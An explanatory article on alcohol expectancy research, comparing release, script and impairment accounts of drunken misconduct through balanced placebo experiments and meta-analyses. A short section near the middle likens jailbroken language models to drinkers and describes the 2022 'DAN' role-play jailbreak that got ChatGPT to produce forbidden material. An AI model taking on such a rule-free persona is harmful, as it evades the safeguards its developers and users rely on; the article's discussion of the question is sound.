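# Alcohol expectancy and learned drunken behavior, and what they suggest about jailbroken AI models

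## Two explanations of drunken misconduct

Alcohol expectancy is a person's belief about what alcohol does to mood, thought or conduct. Psychologists and anthropologists study these beliefs because they bear on why people often behave worse when drunk. One explanation is that alcohol releases drives that people restrain when sober. Another is that drinkers behave as their society has taught them drunk people behave.

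In a hypothetical case, a man whom everyone at his office considers mild has four drinks in two hours at a leaving party and loudly tells a colleague that she got her job by flattering the boss. He has never spoken to her like that before. The next morning he apologizes and blames the wine.

Most people would say that the wine loosened his tongue. On this view, he had resented her for some time, and his manners kept him from showing it until he drank. In this release account, which researchers usually call the disinhibition model, alcohol removes restraint and lets existing drives show. *Alcohol and Disinhibition* (Room and Collins, 1983) collects the papers and discussions of a California conference on the subject. Two of the speakers, Stephen Woods and James Guy Mansfield, defined disinhibition as the activation of behaviors that various controlling influences normally suppress.

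The release account usually includes some brain anatomy. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Factors Influencing Individual Responses to Drugs* says that alcohol depresses the part of the cortex that controls judgment and spares the deeper structures responsible for desire. Aaron White of the US National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism gave a more careful version in Live Science's *Are people more honest when they're drunk?*. He said that alcohol dampens signals in the prefrontal cortex, which controls impulses, and also quiets the amygdala, whose warning signals normally help a sober person avoid social blunders.

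The biology is more complicated than the textbook picture. Woods and Mansfield pointed out that alcohol spreads through the whole brain within minutes and alters how nerve cells work in virtually every region. They knew of no evidence that cells in the cortex are especially sensitive to it, and thought it more likely that alcohol affects the cortex through a brainstem network that governs arousal. Animal experiments gave mixed results. At the same conference, the sociologist Harry Levine described a graduate student who gave up after two years of trying to get rats to lose their inhibitions on alcohol. Mansfield replied that one kind of experiment does tend to work, in which rats that have learned both to approach a place and to fear it go closer after alcohol. The philosopher Herbert Fingarette doubted that this explains much about people, since a rat's learned avoidance is very different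 from a conscience.

On the script account, drunken conduct follows a learned idea of how drunk people behave. The man at the party has picked up from films, family gatherings and office gossip that drunk people blurt out insults and that others forgive them the next day. After four drinks he feels different, he and everyone around him think he is drunk, and he behaves as drunk men in his circle do. He need not be faking, because people follow many social rules without noticing. According to Room's introduction to the conference volume, alcohol plays a real but modest part. It changes how drinkers feel, and culture, circumstance and personality determine how they interpret the feeling.

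The best-known statement of the script account is *Drunken Comportment* (1969), by Craig MacAndrew and Robert Edgerton. TIME's review of the book, *The Rules of Drunkenness*, summarized the theory they were attacking as the idea that alcohol "unshackles the primordial beast". MacAndrew and Edgerton objected that drunken behavior is remarkably inconsistent. Macmillan gives the example of Joe, who picks a fight at a bar one night, is charming and stops a fight on another, and sits worrying about his problems on a third. If alcohol simply removed restraint, it should do so every time. A defender of the release account can answer that Joe had different things on his mind each night. That answer is hard to refute from anecdotes, which is one reason researchers turned to experiments and to comparisons between societies.

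The main third option is the impairment account, in which alcohol narrows attention and weakens self-control without revealing hidden motives or supplying a role. The man notices a smirk, feels irritated, and fails to think about the next morning. Claude Steele and Robert Josephs named this condition alcohol myopia, which *Alcohol and Violence in the Emergency Room* describes as a shortsightedness in which the immediate and obvious parts of a situation have too much influence. An earlier analysis, *Alcohol and social behavior I* (Steele and Southwick, 1985), pooled 34 studies and sorted the tests by whether people had both a strong urge to act and a strong reason to hold back. When they had both, drunk participants behaved one standard deviation (a common measure of how much people differ) more extremely than sober ones. When they did not, the difference was a tenth of that. In an experiment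 by Giancola and Corman, which Sevincer, Oettingen and Lerner (2012) describe, drunk participants were more aggressive than sober ones when provocation held their attention, but less aggressive when something distracted them. This result is even harder to reconcile with the release account, because losing restraint alone should not make someone less aggressive than a sober person.

### Three claims in one remark

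When the man's colleagues say that the wine brought it out of him, they run three claims together:

- alcohol changes conduct, so that people who have been drinking act differently from how they act sober;
- the change comes from the drug;
- the change shows what the person really wants.

The release account depends on all of these claims. Supporters of the script account agree that conduct changes but deny that the chemistry of alcohol determines what form the change takes. Supporters of the impairment account agree that the drug causes the change but deny that the insult reveals the man's settled opinion of his colleague. The flash of irritation was certainly his, but so were the reasons that would have stopped him if he had been sober, namely that he rather likes her and would be ashamed of himself.

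The insult may also reveal a real wish even if the drug did not release it. If the man knows that people excuse drunks, he may use the party to say something he has wanted to say for months. MacAndrew and Edgerton use the term "time out" for a period in which a society holds people less to account, and a person can take advantage of one. So an experiment showing that the drug does not release such insults does not by itself show that the man didn't mean his. Room noted how readily people use drink as an excuse, and quoted a defendant in Abscam, an FBI bribery sting, who offered the explanation "I was drinking FBI bourbon, big glasses of it."

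The proverb *in vino veritas*, "in wine, there is truth", expresses the claim that drinking reveals what people really want. It is usually credited to the Roman writer Pliny the Elder, though the Greeks expressed the idea earlier. Tacitus wrote that the Germanic peoples held councils at feasts because they believed drunk men could not hide their true thoughts. Surprisingly little research has tested this belief.

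Suchotzki, Crombez and colleagues, in *In Vino Veritas?* (2015), tested one version of the idea. A person who lies has to hold back the true answer, which comes to mind first. Alcohol makes it harder to hold back a response, so it ought to make lying harder. They recruited 104 visitors at a science festival in the Netherlands, who had drunk as much or as little as they liked, and analyzed the results of 88. Participants pressed keys in response to letters and tried to hold back the keypress when they heard a tone. Then they answered simple questions, such as whether Amsterdam is in Switzerland, truthfully or falsely according to a color on the screen. They took about a sixth of a second longer to lie than to tell the truth. People with more alcohol in their blood were slower to stop a keypress, but lying was not measurably harder for them.

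A later laboratory study avoided the problem that heavier drinkers at a festival might differ from lighter ones in other ways. Suchotzki, May and Gamer (2020), in *No effect of moderate alcohol intake on the detection of concealed identity*, randomly gave 177 people a drink with or without a real dose of alcohol and had them deny recognizing their own names, birthdays and parents' names. The delay that reveals recognition averaged 78 milliseconds in the alcohol group and 69 in the sober group, a difference well within chance. Both studies involved modest amounts of alcohol and lies told on instruction by pressing a button, which is not very close to voicing a grudge at an office party.

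Studies of personality come somewhat closer to testing whether alcohol reveals the real person. In *An Experimental Investigation of Drunk Personality Using Self and Observer Reports*, Winograd and colleagues (2017) brought 156 people into the laboratory in groups of friends, gave half of them alcohol, and had trained raters judge recordings of the sessions. Participants described broad differences between their sober and drunk personalities. The raters saw fewer, and the only change that held up across all the measures was that drinkers became more extraverted. In *Self-Expression While Drinking Alcohol*, Orehek, Human and colleagues (2020) asked whether drinking makes first impressions more accurate, as it should if it reveals the real person. According to KMJ's *Indulgence Impacts Personality Perception*, an article on the findings, observers saw drinkers more positively but did not judge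 their personalities more accurately, and judged their extraversion less accurately.

Drunk people may still sometimes reveal a true opinion. White told Live Science that alcohol makes people more likely to say whatever is on their minds, which may be the truth or may only seem true to them at the time. Someone who overhears the insult cannot tell which it was.

### Clumsiness, conduct and belief

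The script account is meant to explain drunken comportment, which is the way people conduct themselves when drunk. It is not meant to explain motor effects such as slurring and stumbling, which the man may also have shown. Because alcohol obviously causes the motor effects, it is easy to assume that it causes rudeness and violence in the same way. According to historical work that Levine presented to the conference, Americans in the eighteenth century thought that alcohol made people clumsy, but they did not come to believe that it made people vicious or violent until the nineteenth. This history leaves open whether drinkers' conduct changed along with the belief.

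The script account depends on two beliefs, one about what is in the glass and one about what alcohol does to people. Researchers call the first dosage-set. Suppose that the bartender had been pouring the man alcohol-free wine all evening and the man thought it was ordinary wine. His dosage-set would be wrong, but he would still believe he had been drinking. The second belief is his alcohol expectancy, which might be that wine makes people rude, sleepy or affectionate. On the script account he needs both beliefs to produce the insult, since a man who thinks he is drunk and expects drunkenness to make him affectionate should start hugging people. Alan Lang, a psychologist at the conference, also counted the beliefs of the people around the drinker. He defined drinking as consuming a beverage that the drinker and those around him believe to contain alcohol.

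Researchers have often confused the belief that one has drunk alcohol with beliefs about what alcohol does. Giancola (2002), in *Alcohol-Related Aggression during the College Years*, rejects as erroneous the common argument that expectancies do not matter because people who wrongly think they have drunk alcohol are hardly more aggressive than people who know they have not. A fake drink makes people think they have drunk alcohol, but it may increase aggression only in those who already believe that alcohol has that effect. Averaging them with everyone else could hide this effect. *Antisocial Personality Disorder, Alcohol, and Aggression* describes a study that avoided this problem by first asking participants how they thought alcohol influenced behavior. The researchers then gave them a drink that supposedly contained alcohol but had no significant amount. The participants showed more of whatever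 behavior they had said alcohol would increase.

### What each account predicts

The accounts can all explain the insult after the fact, so the party cannot decide between them. They part company in less ordinary cases.

| Case | Release account | Script account | Impairment account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man wrongly thinks he has drunk alcohol | He acts as he does sober | He acts as he expects drunk people to act | He acts as he does sober |
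| A man has drunk alcohol without knowing it | He misbehaves, if he has drives to release | He may be clumsy, but otherwise acts as he does sober | He misbehaves if a provocation holds his attention |
| Two societies drink the same amount | Misconduct is similar in both | Misconduct differs with local ideas of drunkenness | Misconduct differs only as far as the drinking settings do |

These are the accounts in their pure forms, and supporters of each can explain some of the evidence against it. If a man misbehaves after drinking unawares, a supporter of the expectancy account can say that he may have felt dizzy and worked out why. This is a standing problem for the balanced placebo design, a two-by-two experiment that crosses what participants drink with what they are told they drink. A supporter of the release account can say that two societies suppress different drives, so drinking releases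 different ones. The accounts may also each be partly right. *Harmful Alcohol Use* raises the possibility that the drug and the expectancy work together to encourage aggression, and adds that even the two combined are not enough to cause it without other factors.

The first two rows mainly separate the script account from its two rivals, which both attribute misconduct to the drug. To tell the rivals apart, an experimenter has to give everyone alcohol and vary the surroundings. MacDonald, Fong and colleagues (2000) describe the contrast for risky sex in *Alcohol myopia and condom use*. If alcohol simply disinhibits, drunk people should take risks whatever cues surround them. If it narrows attention, the cues should matter a great deal, and a prominent enough warning might even make drunk people more careful than sober ones.

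### The same question about language models

A similar question has come up about AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that developers first train a model only to predict text, using vast amounts of it. The resulting base model has no default personality and continues whatever text it receives in a matching style. Later training, called post-training, makes it act as a helpful assistant and refuse some requests. The assistant is a persona, a character with traits and aims, and the same model can portray many others. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its post-training taught it to refuse. In a famous example from December 2022, users told ChatGPT to pretend to be DAN, short for "do anything now", a character free of the usual rules, and the model produced forbidden material in that character.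 Researchers disagree about how to explain such behavior. Post-training may have been holding back tendencies that were there all along, as in the release account of drunkenness, or the users may simply have given the model a role, which it played by drawing on its training text.

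## Experiments that separate drinking from believing one has drunk

People who drink usually know that they are drinking, so observers can't tell whether the alcohol or the belief caused their behavior. An ordinary drug trial doesn't separate the two either. According to Oxford University Press' *Web Box 10.1 Pharmacology in Action*, people in both groups of such a trial generally assume that they are getting the drug. Comparing the groups therefore shows the effect of the drug but not the effect of the belief, which both groups share.

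In the early 1970s psychologists began using the balanced placebo design to separate the effects of drinking alcohol from the effects of believing one has drunk it. Researchers randomly assign participants to four groups. They tell two groups that their drink contains alcohol and the other two that it is only tonic water. In each pair, one group gets the drink it was told to expect and the other gets the opposite.

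Suppose researchers use the design to study rudeness, which they score from 0 to 10. The table lists the four groups with an invented average score for each.

| | Given alcohol | Given tonic |
|---|---|---|
| **Told alcohol** | Alcohol condition: 6 | Placebo condition: 5.5 |
| **Told tonic** | Antiplacebo condition: 3.5 | Control condition: 3 |

Bushman and Cooper (1990), in *Effects of Alcohol on Human Aggression*, explain which comparisons separate the effect of belief from the effect of the drug. The placebo condition differs from the control condition only in what people believe, so the difference between them, here 5.5 − 3 = 2.5 points, is the effect of belief without the drug. The antiplacebo condition differs from the control condition only in what people drink, so that difference, 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 points, is the effect of the drug on people who don't know they have had it.

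Each of these comparisons leaves out half of the participants. The usual analysis takes in all four groups. With A for the average score in the alcohol condition, P for placebo, N for antiplacebo and C for control, the formulas are:

- belief effect = (A + P)/2 − (N + C)/2 = 5.75 − 3.25 = 2.5
- drug effect = (A + N)/2 − (P + C)/2 = 4.75 − 4.25 = 0.5
- interaction = (A − P) − (N − C) = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

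The interaction measures whether alcohol makes more difference to people who know they are drinking it than to people who don't. In the example, alcohol makes the same half-point difference to both groups, so the effects of the belief and the drug add up to the 3-point difference between the alcohol and control conditions.

The effects may not simply add up. If A were 8 instead of 6, the belief effect would be 3.5, the drug effect 1.5 and the interaction 2. The two simple comparisons with the control group would still give 2.5 and 0.5, leaving 2 of the 5 points between A and C unexplained. This pattern would fit the suggestion in *Harmful Alcohol Use* that the drug and the expectancy work together.

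The researchers manipulate only what participants believe about the drink. Norris (1994) says in *Alcohol and Female Sexuality* that this belief "presumably" affects participants through the alcohol expectancies they bring with them.

### Disguising the drink

The classic disguise is vodka in tonic water, because people find a small amount of vodka hard to taste in it. Researchers also hide the purpose of the experiment, for instance by saying they want opinions on brands of vodka or tonic.

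The placebo condition is the easier one to set up. In *Empirically based comparisons of the reliability and validity of common quantification approaches*, a study of the startle reflex, the experimenters poured water from a vodka bottle into fruit juice while the participant watched. They had secretly misted the drink with alcohol and floated two milliliters of alcohol on top, so that the first sip smelled and tasted of alcohol.

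People in the antiplacebo condition drink alcohol and feel its effects, but must still believe they have had none. Bègue, Subra and colleagues (2008), in *A message in a bottle*, made this plausible by inventing a food-tasting company called Stat-Food, with its own posters and uniformed hostesses, and recruiting men in Grenoble to taste energy foods. To explain the cocktail's flavor, they told the men in the antiplacebo groups that it was a new product for people who like the taste of alcohol but don't want to drink it. They also played loud music and gave the men tasks to keep them from noticing how they felt. They extended the design to nine groups by combining three actual doses (none, medium and high) with the same three claimed doses. Researchers still argue about how often such experiments fool participants.

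### The ethics of lying to participants

An often-cited article on the balanced placebo design defended its deception as "no greater than is involved in any study using placebos". Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005) reject this defense in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*. In an ordinary trial, researchers truthfully tell participants that they will get either the drug or a placebo, without saying which. In the balanced placebo design, researchers tell two of the four groups something false about what they are getting.

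Miller and colleagues also reject the comparison with everyday white lies, because people usually tell those to benefit the person they deceive, and participants in an experiment get no such benefit. Participants agree to take part without knowing what they are agreeing to, and some feel distressed when they learn the truth. Explaining everything afterward may reduce the harm, but Miller and colleagues think it does not cancel the wrong, just as paying damages does not cancel an injury.

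They propose "authorized deception". The consent form would say that the researchers have deliberately misdescribed parts of the study, that an independent committee has checked that the form describes the major risks accurately, and that participants will get an explanation at the end. People who know this may become suspicious and spoil the results. An experiment by Holmes and Bennett offers limited reassurance. They told psychology students to expect painful electric shocks that never came. They had warned some of the students that psychologists occasionally use deception, and those students were just as anxious as the others. But that warning is much weaker than telling people that the study they are joining misleads them.

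Consent is also a problem, because people in the antiplacebo condition drink alcohol after being told there is none in their drink. Bègue and colleagues got a kind of indirect consent by reading each man a list of 30 ingredients over the telephone, supposedly to rule out allergies, and excluding anyone who objected to alcohol. They also asked the men in the high-dose groups to set aside seven hours, presumably so that nobody would leave drunk without knowing it.

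Some researchers leave out the group that drinks alcohol without knowing it. *The effect of alcohol and placebo on post-error adjustments*, a study of 45 men, omits it on ethical grounds and argues that the placebo condition is enough to separate the physical effects of alcohol from the psychological ones. *Moderate acute alcohol use impairs intentional inhibition rather than stimulus-driven inhibition* omits it because the condition is difficult to carry out. With the three remaining groups, researchers can still compare alcohol with placebo and placebo with control, but they cannot calculate the interaction between drinking and believing one has drunk. They also learn nothing about people who have drunk unknowingly, the case on which the release and script accounts disagree most sharply.

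### How much alcoholics drink

The experiment that made the design well known in alcohol research was about drinking itself. In 1973 most specialists regarded alcoholism as a disease whose main symptom was loss of control. William Miller writes in *Loss of Control Drinking In Alcoholics* (1995) that they generally assumed the cause was physical, and that once an alcoholic had any alcohol, more drinking followed automatically.

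Marlatt, Demming and Reid (1973), in *Loss-of-control drinking in alcoholics*, tested this on alcoholics who were still drinking and on social drinkers. They asked each person to compare three supposedly different drinks and rate them on adjectives such as "sweet" and "strong". Participants could drink as much as they liked while deciding. The ratings were a pretext for secretly measuring how much they drank.

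Both the alcoholics and the social drinkers drank more when they believed that the drinks contained vodka. Whether the drinks actually contained any made no significant difference. Belief had a larger effect on the alcoholics, which is a problem for the disease theory, because it holds that alcohol sets off a physical reaction in them. When the researchers later asked how strong the drinks had been, the answers also depended on what people had been told rather than on what they had drunk, which suggests that the disguise worked.

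A taste test is very different from a binge, and the result may not hold for everyone. Stockwell and colleagues later repeated the experiment with dependent drinkers and got the same main finding, but William Miller notes that among severely dependent drinkers, whether the drink actually contained alcohol did predict craving.

People had attributed a striking change in behavior to the chemistry of alcohol, but the experiment found the change in people who had drunk no alcohol. Although drinking a lot of tonic water is not misconduct, the same reasoning applies to misconduct.

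### Electric shocks

In 1975, Lang, Goeckner, Adesso and Marlatt applied the same method to aggression in male social drinkers. Zeichner (1978), in *Alcohol and Aggression*, gives the dose as 1.3 milliliters of pure alcohol per kilogram of body weight, or between five and six standard American drinks for a 75-kilogram man.

The researchers measured aggression with a version of a task that the psychologist Arnold Buss devised. As Bushman and Cooper describe it, the experimenter says that the study is about how punishment affects learning, and a rigged lottery makes the participant the teacher. The learner is the experimenter's accomplice. Each time the learner makes a mistake, the participant punishes him with an electric shock and chooses its strength and duration. Stronger shocks count as more aggression.

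Some of the men were provoked and others were not. Oxford University Press' *Web Box 10.2 Drugs and Society* reproduces the results as a graph, with approximate shock levels for each group at four points in the session. The figures below are averages of those four points, on a scale that runs to about 10.

| | Told and given alcohol | Told alcohol, given tonic | Told tonic, given alcohol | Told and given tonic | Belief effect | Drug effect |
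|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Provoked** | 4.9 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| **Unprovoked** | 4.6 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

Men who thought they had drunk alcohol gave stronger shocks, whatever they had really drunk. Alcohol itself barely changed the average shock. The interaction between belief and alcohol was about 0.3 for the provoked men and −0.7 for the others, so it had no consistent direction.

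This fits the script account much better than the release account. Men who unknowingly drank alcohol gave about the same shocks as sober men. The unprovoked men had no grievance against the learner, yet believing they had drunk alcohol raised their shocks at least as much as it did for the provoked men. A supporter of the release account could reply that the unprovoked men brought some general hostility into the laboratory, but it would still be odd for tonic water to release it.

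Other laboratories were getting different results at the time. Zeichner's review of them describes a 1972 experiment by Shuntich and Taylor in which men who had drunk bourbon, at only about a third of Lang's dose, chose significantly higher shocks than men who had drunk a placebo or nothing. In 1975, Taylor and Gammon found that a high dose of alcohol produced more aggression than a low one, and that a low dose, particularly of vodka, seemed to make men less aggressive. But in 1969, Bennett, Buss and Carpenter had given men up to 1 milliliter of pure alcohol per kilogram of body weight and found no significant increase in aggression.

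The task may account for some of this. Taylor and his colleagues had replaced the teaching exercise with a reaction-time contest. Before each round, the participant sets the shock his opponent will get if the opponent is slower, and afterward he sees what the opponent had set for him. The opponent appears to be trying to hurt him, and according to the impairment account, such repeated provocation should fill a drunk man's attention. In Lang's version, the participant punishes a passive learner, and Zeichner remarks that a man might give shocks to help the learner improve.

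Zeichner ran two experiments using a modified Buss task, recruiting men from varied backgrounds through Montreal radio and television stations. He compared men who had drunk alcohol, men who had drunk a placebo and sober men. The men who had drunk alcohol were significantly more aggressive than both other groups. In one experiment, the unpleasant tones a man heard either depended on the shocks he gave or did not. In the other, the partner who provoked him appeared either malicious or neutral. The placebo and sober groups took these differences into account, but the drunk men gave strong shocks regardless. Zeichner concluded that alcohol disrupts how people process information.

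Zeichner's results may exaggerate the effect. When Bushman and Cooper pooled experiments of this kind, they discarded four extreme values as outliers, and all four came from the published versions of his two studies. Even so, a supporter of the script account has to explain why, in some settings, men who had drunk alcohol behaved worse than men who only thought they had.

### Sexual arousal in men

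Wilson and Lawson (1976) used the design to study erections, which are harder to produce at will than a button press. They showed male college students erotic films of heterosexual and homosexual activity, measured their erections, and asked how aroused they felt. The alcohol was enough to bring the students' blood alcohol to about 0.04%, half the level described as moderately impairing in the startle study.

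At that dose, alcohol itself had no effect on erections. Students who believed they had drunk alcohol had stronger erections and reported more arousal than students who believed they had not, whether or not their drinks contained alcohol. Oxford University Press describes this as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The result is harder to dismiss as playacting than a questionnaire answer would be, because the students were presumably not calculating how a drunk man's body ought to respond. But the belief did not necessarily create the desire. A young man who thinks he has been drinking may feel less embarrassed about responding to an erotic film in a laboratory, and so respond more. On that reading, the desire was already there, and the belief released it without alcohol.

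Abbey, Zawacki and colleagues (2001) report in *Alcohol and Sexual Assault* that many studies found the same effect of believing one has drunk alcohol, and that it extended to reactions to material depicting forced sex. They warn that these reactions may not reflect what people would do in a real situation.

*Alcohol and Erectile Response* describes an experiment with a higher dose of alcohol, which aimed for a blood alcohol level of 0.10%. Men's erections were weaker at that dose than when they were sober. The paper also notes that earlier findings were inconsistent, perhaps because the effect depends on whether a man is trying to increase or suppress his arousal. Wilson and Lawson's null result for the drug therefore applies to a small dose in a particular setting. People commonly believe that alcohol increases arousal. If enough of it instead reduces men's physical response, men did not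 learn this belief simply by observing what alcohol does to their bodies.

### Sexual arousal in women

The same experiments had different results with women. According to Norris, studies using the balanced placebo design found that believing they had drunk alcohol had no measurable effect on women's sexual arousal.

As women's blood alcohol rose, blood flow to the vagina fell, and orgasms took longer and were less intense, yet the women reported feeling more aroused. Men's reports generally agreed with the physical measurements.

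The simplest version of the script account has trouble explaining why belief had no effect on the women. Norris says that women and men hold essentially the same expectancies about alcohol and sex, with about half of each believing that alcohol enhances sexual behavior or makes people less inhibited. If the women believed both that they had drunk alcohol and that alcohol is arousing, they should have responded as the men did.

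Norris discusses the possibility that women have more reason to hold back, because society disapproves of women who show sexual pleasure and because they risk an unwanted pregnancy. On this account, neither believing they have had a drink nor the small doses that experimenters can disguise would be enough to overcome this. A larger dose may reduce the conflict, which would explain why women feel more aroused as they drink more. Norris finds the idea appealing but says nobody has tested it rigorously.

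Abbey and colleagues instead say that women expect fewer benefits than men do from combining alcohol and sex, because women who drink risk a reputation for promiscuity and are more vulnerable to assault. They also describe the results for women as inconsistent, whereas Norris reports no effect at all. If Abbey and colleagues are right about what women expect, the results are much weaker evidence against the script account. Women would have learned a different idea of what happens to a drunk woman, one that doesn't make an erotic film more exciting.

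The rise in felt arousal also has more than one possible explanation. Alcohol may have relieved a conflict and let the women enjoy what they were watching, which is a version of the release account. Or they may have noticed that they felt warm and light-headed and taken this for arousal, as they had learned to expect. The fall in physical response fits the second explanation somewhat better, because if alcohol had released an existing desire, the body should have shown it too. This evidence is limited. Norris notes that the studies were few and small, and that most of the women were young and had fairly liberal attitudes to sex.

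### What researchers concluded by about 1980

These experiments convinced many psychologists that beliefs caused much of the behavior people had attributed to alcohol. In *The Think-Drink Effect*, Marlatt and Rohsenow (1981) wrote in *Psychology Today* that psychological processes influenced some drinking behavior at least as much as alcohol's physical effects did. People who drank tonic water would act in stereotypical ways if they thought it was vodka and tonic.

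William Miller later summarized dozens of these studies as showing that belief about the drink influences social effects such as aggression, humor, sexual arousal and anxiety, while the amount of alcohol mostly determines how badly people do on tests of movement and memory. This is roughly the distinction between drunken comportment and clumsiness, and the eighteenth-century Americans in Levine's history made much the same one.

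In these experiments, some people changed their behavior without drinking alcohol, and others drank alcohol but didn't change their behavior in the expected way. Both results count against the simple release account, which holds that aggression or desire appears because alcohol removes restraint.

These experiments do not show that people's drunken behavior is insincere. A man in the placebo condition thinks he has been drinking, so he too can use alcohol as an excuse. Researchers cannot tell from this design whether his stronger shocks reflect a learned idea of how drunk people behave or a real wish to hurt someone.

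Alcohol itself impaired movement and memory in these experiments, and at higher doses it weakened erections. A drug effect that isn't statistically significant may still exist but be too small for the experiment to detect. Drug effects are also harder to find because researchers have to disguise the alcohol, which is much easier with a little vodka than a lot. The design is therefore most convincing at low doses, where the drug has the least effect, and can't be used to study someone who has had eight drinks.

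In *Alcohol and social behavior I*, Steele and Southwick observed that researchers had shown beliefs about alcohol could change social behavior but knew less about how alcohol itself changed it. The evidence for an effect of belief held up better for sexual behavior than for aggression. By 2001, Abbey and colleagues had concluded that alcohol's effects on aggression came mainly from the drug, because in most balanced placebo studies the people who became more aggressive were those who had drunk alcohol.

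## Pooled results and whether participants were deceived

By the early 1980s psychologists had run dozens of experiments on alcohol and social behavior, but most were small and their results conflicted. Several teams tried to resolve the disagreement with meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many experiments. They put electric shocks, insults and questionnaire scores on a common scale by calculating an effect size, d, the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. If drunk men choose an average shock of 5, sober men choose 4, and the pooled standard deviation is 2, then d is 0.5. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

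Steele and Southwick published the first of these analyses in 1985. They found that alcohol changes people's behavior mainly when they have strong reasons both to act and to hold back. According to *Alcohol and social behavior I*, this pattern held with few exceptions across 12 kinds of behavior and was stronger at higher doses, and drinkers' expectancies did not explain it. The release and impairment accounts both predict the pattern, because alcohol cannot weaken restraint where there is none. The script account may also be able to explain it. An excuse is useful only for behavior that would otherwise get someone into trouble, so people who take advantage of a time out should also change most when they have a reason to hold back.

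Hull and Bond (1986) analyzed only experiments with the balanced placebo design. Bushman and Cooper report that just five of the 34 articles in that analysis dealt with aggression. Hull and Bond concluded that alcohol increases aggression and that believing one has drunk it does not. Lang and his colleagues had found the reverse with electric shocks.

### The four comparisons

Bushman and Cooper's meta-analysis covered 30 experiments in which men who had fewer than 20 drinks a week were given a chance to be aggressive toward another man. They calculated a separate average for each way of comparing the groups. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that would fit the data. If the range includes zero, there may be no effect.

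| Comparison | What differs between the groups | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol against control | The drink and the belief | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| Alcohol against placebo | The drink, when everyone expects alcohol | 0.61 | 0.51 to 0.70 |
| Antiplacebo against control | The drink, when everyone expects tonic | 0.06 | −0.17 to 0.29 |
| Placebo against control | The belief | 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.29 |

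Men who knowingly drank alcohol were more aggressive than men who knew they were sober. But alcohol made almost no difference to how aggressive men were if they thought they were drinking tonic, and believing they had drunk alcohol made almost no difference if they were sober. Bushman and Cooper concluded that alcohol does cause aggression, but that neither the drug nor the belief does much alone. The evidence for the second conclusion is thin, because only four studies tested the drug alone (antiplacebo against control) and only six tested the belief alone (placebo against control).

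Lang's experiment was not among the 30 because its participants were heavy drinkers. Bushman and Cooper pooled it separately with five other balanced placebo experiments on heavy drinkers. None of the four comparisons showed a reliable effect, and men who wrongly believed they had drunk alcohol were, if anything, less aggressive than the control group (d = −0.33). The pooled results therefore did not support the best-known evidence that belief causes aggression, although three of the other five experiments measured verbal aggression instead of shocks.

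The effect of alcohol also depended heavily on whether the experimenter knew who had drunk what. Drunk men were clearly more aggressive than the control group when the experimenter knew (d = 0.46), but the difference disappeared when the experimenter did not know (−0.13). The effect relative to placebo fell from 0.76 to 0.28 but remained reliable. Only 11 of the 30 reports mentioned keeping the experimenter unaware, and Bushman and Cooper evidently counted the others as not having done so. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that experimenters treated men differently when they knew the men were drunk. These results give some reason to include the beliefs of the people around the drinker in the definition of drinking, as Lang did.

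Some of the experiments also varied the situation. Taylor and Sears found that alcohol made no difference to aggression in men under no pressure to be aggressive (d = 0.00), a small difference in men under mild pressure (0.12) and a larger one in men under strong pressure (0.31). Jeavons and Taylor found that drunk men were much more aggressive than men who had drunk a placebo (0.93), but not when the researchers introduced a norm of low aggression. In a 1982 experiment by Zeichner and colleagues, alcohol's effect on shock strength was 0.67 when men had no special instructions and 0.08 when something distracted them from how harshly their opponent was treating them. These results fit the impairment account best, because the drunk men followed whatever was most prominent. Pointing out a norm should not remove a drive that alcohol had released, though it might stop men from acting out a learned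 role if they look to those around them for how a drunk man should behave.

### Later reviews

Exum (2006), in a review also called *Alcohol and Aggression*, compared the findings of seven meta-analyses and concluded more firmly that expectancy has a minimal effect. She also rejected the idea that alcohol inevitably releases an innate tendency to aggression. She favored a model in which alcohol weakens people's usual control over their behavior, and provocation, frustration or a quarrel gives them a reason to attack someone. This model is close to the impairment account.

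Most of this evidence came from men. *Aggression in Women* notes that two meta-analyses from the 1990s found reliable effects of alcohol on men's aggression but not on women's, though both included too few women to detect a modest effect. Giancola, Levinson and colleagues later gave 526 people alcohol or a placebo before a contest with electric shocks (*Men and Women, Alcohol and Aggression*, 2009). Alcohol increased aggression in both sexes, but more in men.

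*The proximal effects of acute alcohol use on female aggression* (Crane, Licata and colleagues, 2017) pooled 12 results for women and found an average effect of 0.17, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.30. *The Proximal Effects of Acute Alcohol Consumption on Male-to-Female Aggression* (Crane, Godleski and colleagues, 2016) pooled 22 studies of men's aggression toward women and found an overall effect about twice as large, at 0.36, with 0.32 for sexual aggression and 0.45 for aggression toward a partner. The figure for women combines comparisons with a placebo and comparisons with no alcohol, so it shows that drinking increased aggression but doesn't separate the effect of the alcohol from the effect of believing one has drunk it.

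Believing they have drunk alcohol seems to have little effect on women in the laboratory. *Understanding alcohol expectancy effects* (2006) summarizes a 2005 symposium at which Norris and colleagues reviewed experiments that gave women a placebo. They concluded that expectancy effects are limited to a few domains.

The sex of the victim may matter as much as the sex of the drinker. Bushman and Cooper separately pooled six experiments that had included women as participants or targets, and found that drunk people of both sexes were more aggressive toward women than toward men. They suggested that alcohol either reduces the inhibition against attacking a woman or provides an excuse for it. But the pattern also appeared in the antiplacebo condition, where alcohol increased aggression toward women with an effect size of 0.51. Those participants had been told they were drinking only tonic, so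 they should have had no excuse. The result rests on seven effect sizes, and it counts against the excuse explanation only if the participants believed what they were told.

### Why the placebo drinkers were so calm

Bushman and Cooper noticed that their figures do not add up. If men who had drunk alcohol were 0.61 above the placebo group, and the placebo group was 0.10 above the control group, the alcohol group should have been about 0.71 above the control group, but it was only 0.25 above.

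Part of the explanation is that the averages came from different experiments, some with all three groups and others with only two. In those with all three, alcohol exceeded placebo by 0.26 and control by 0.11, while placebo fell 0.10 below control. These figures are nearly consistent with one another. The positive average for belief came from a single study that had no alcohol group. In that study, from 1974, J. T. Alioto gave everyone an inert substance and found that those who expected alcohol were the most aggressive and those who expected marijuana the least. The script account predicts that difference, but one study with effects this large (1.03 on average) should not decide the overall result.

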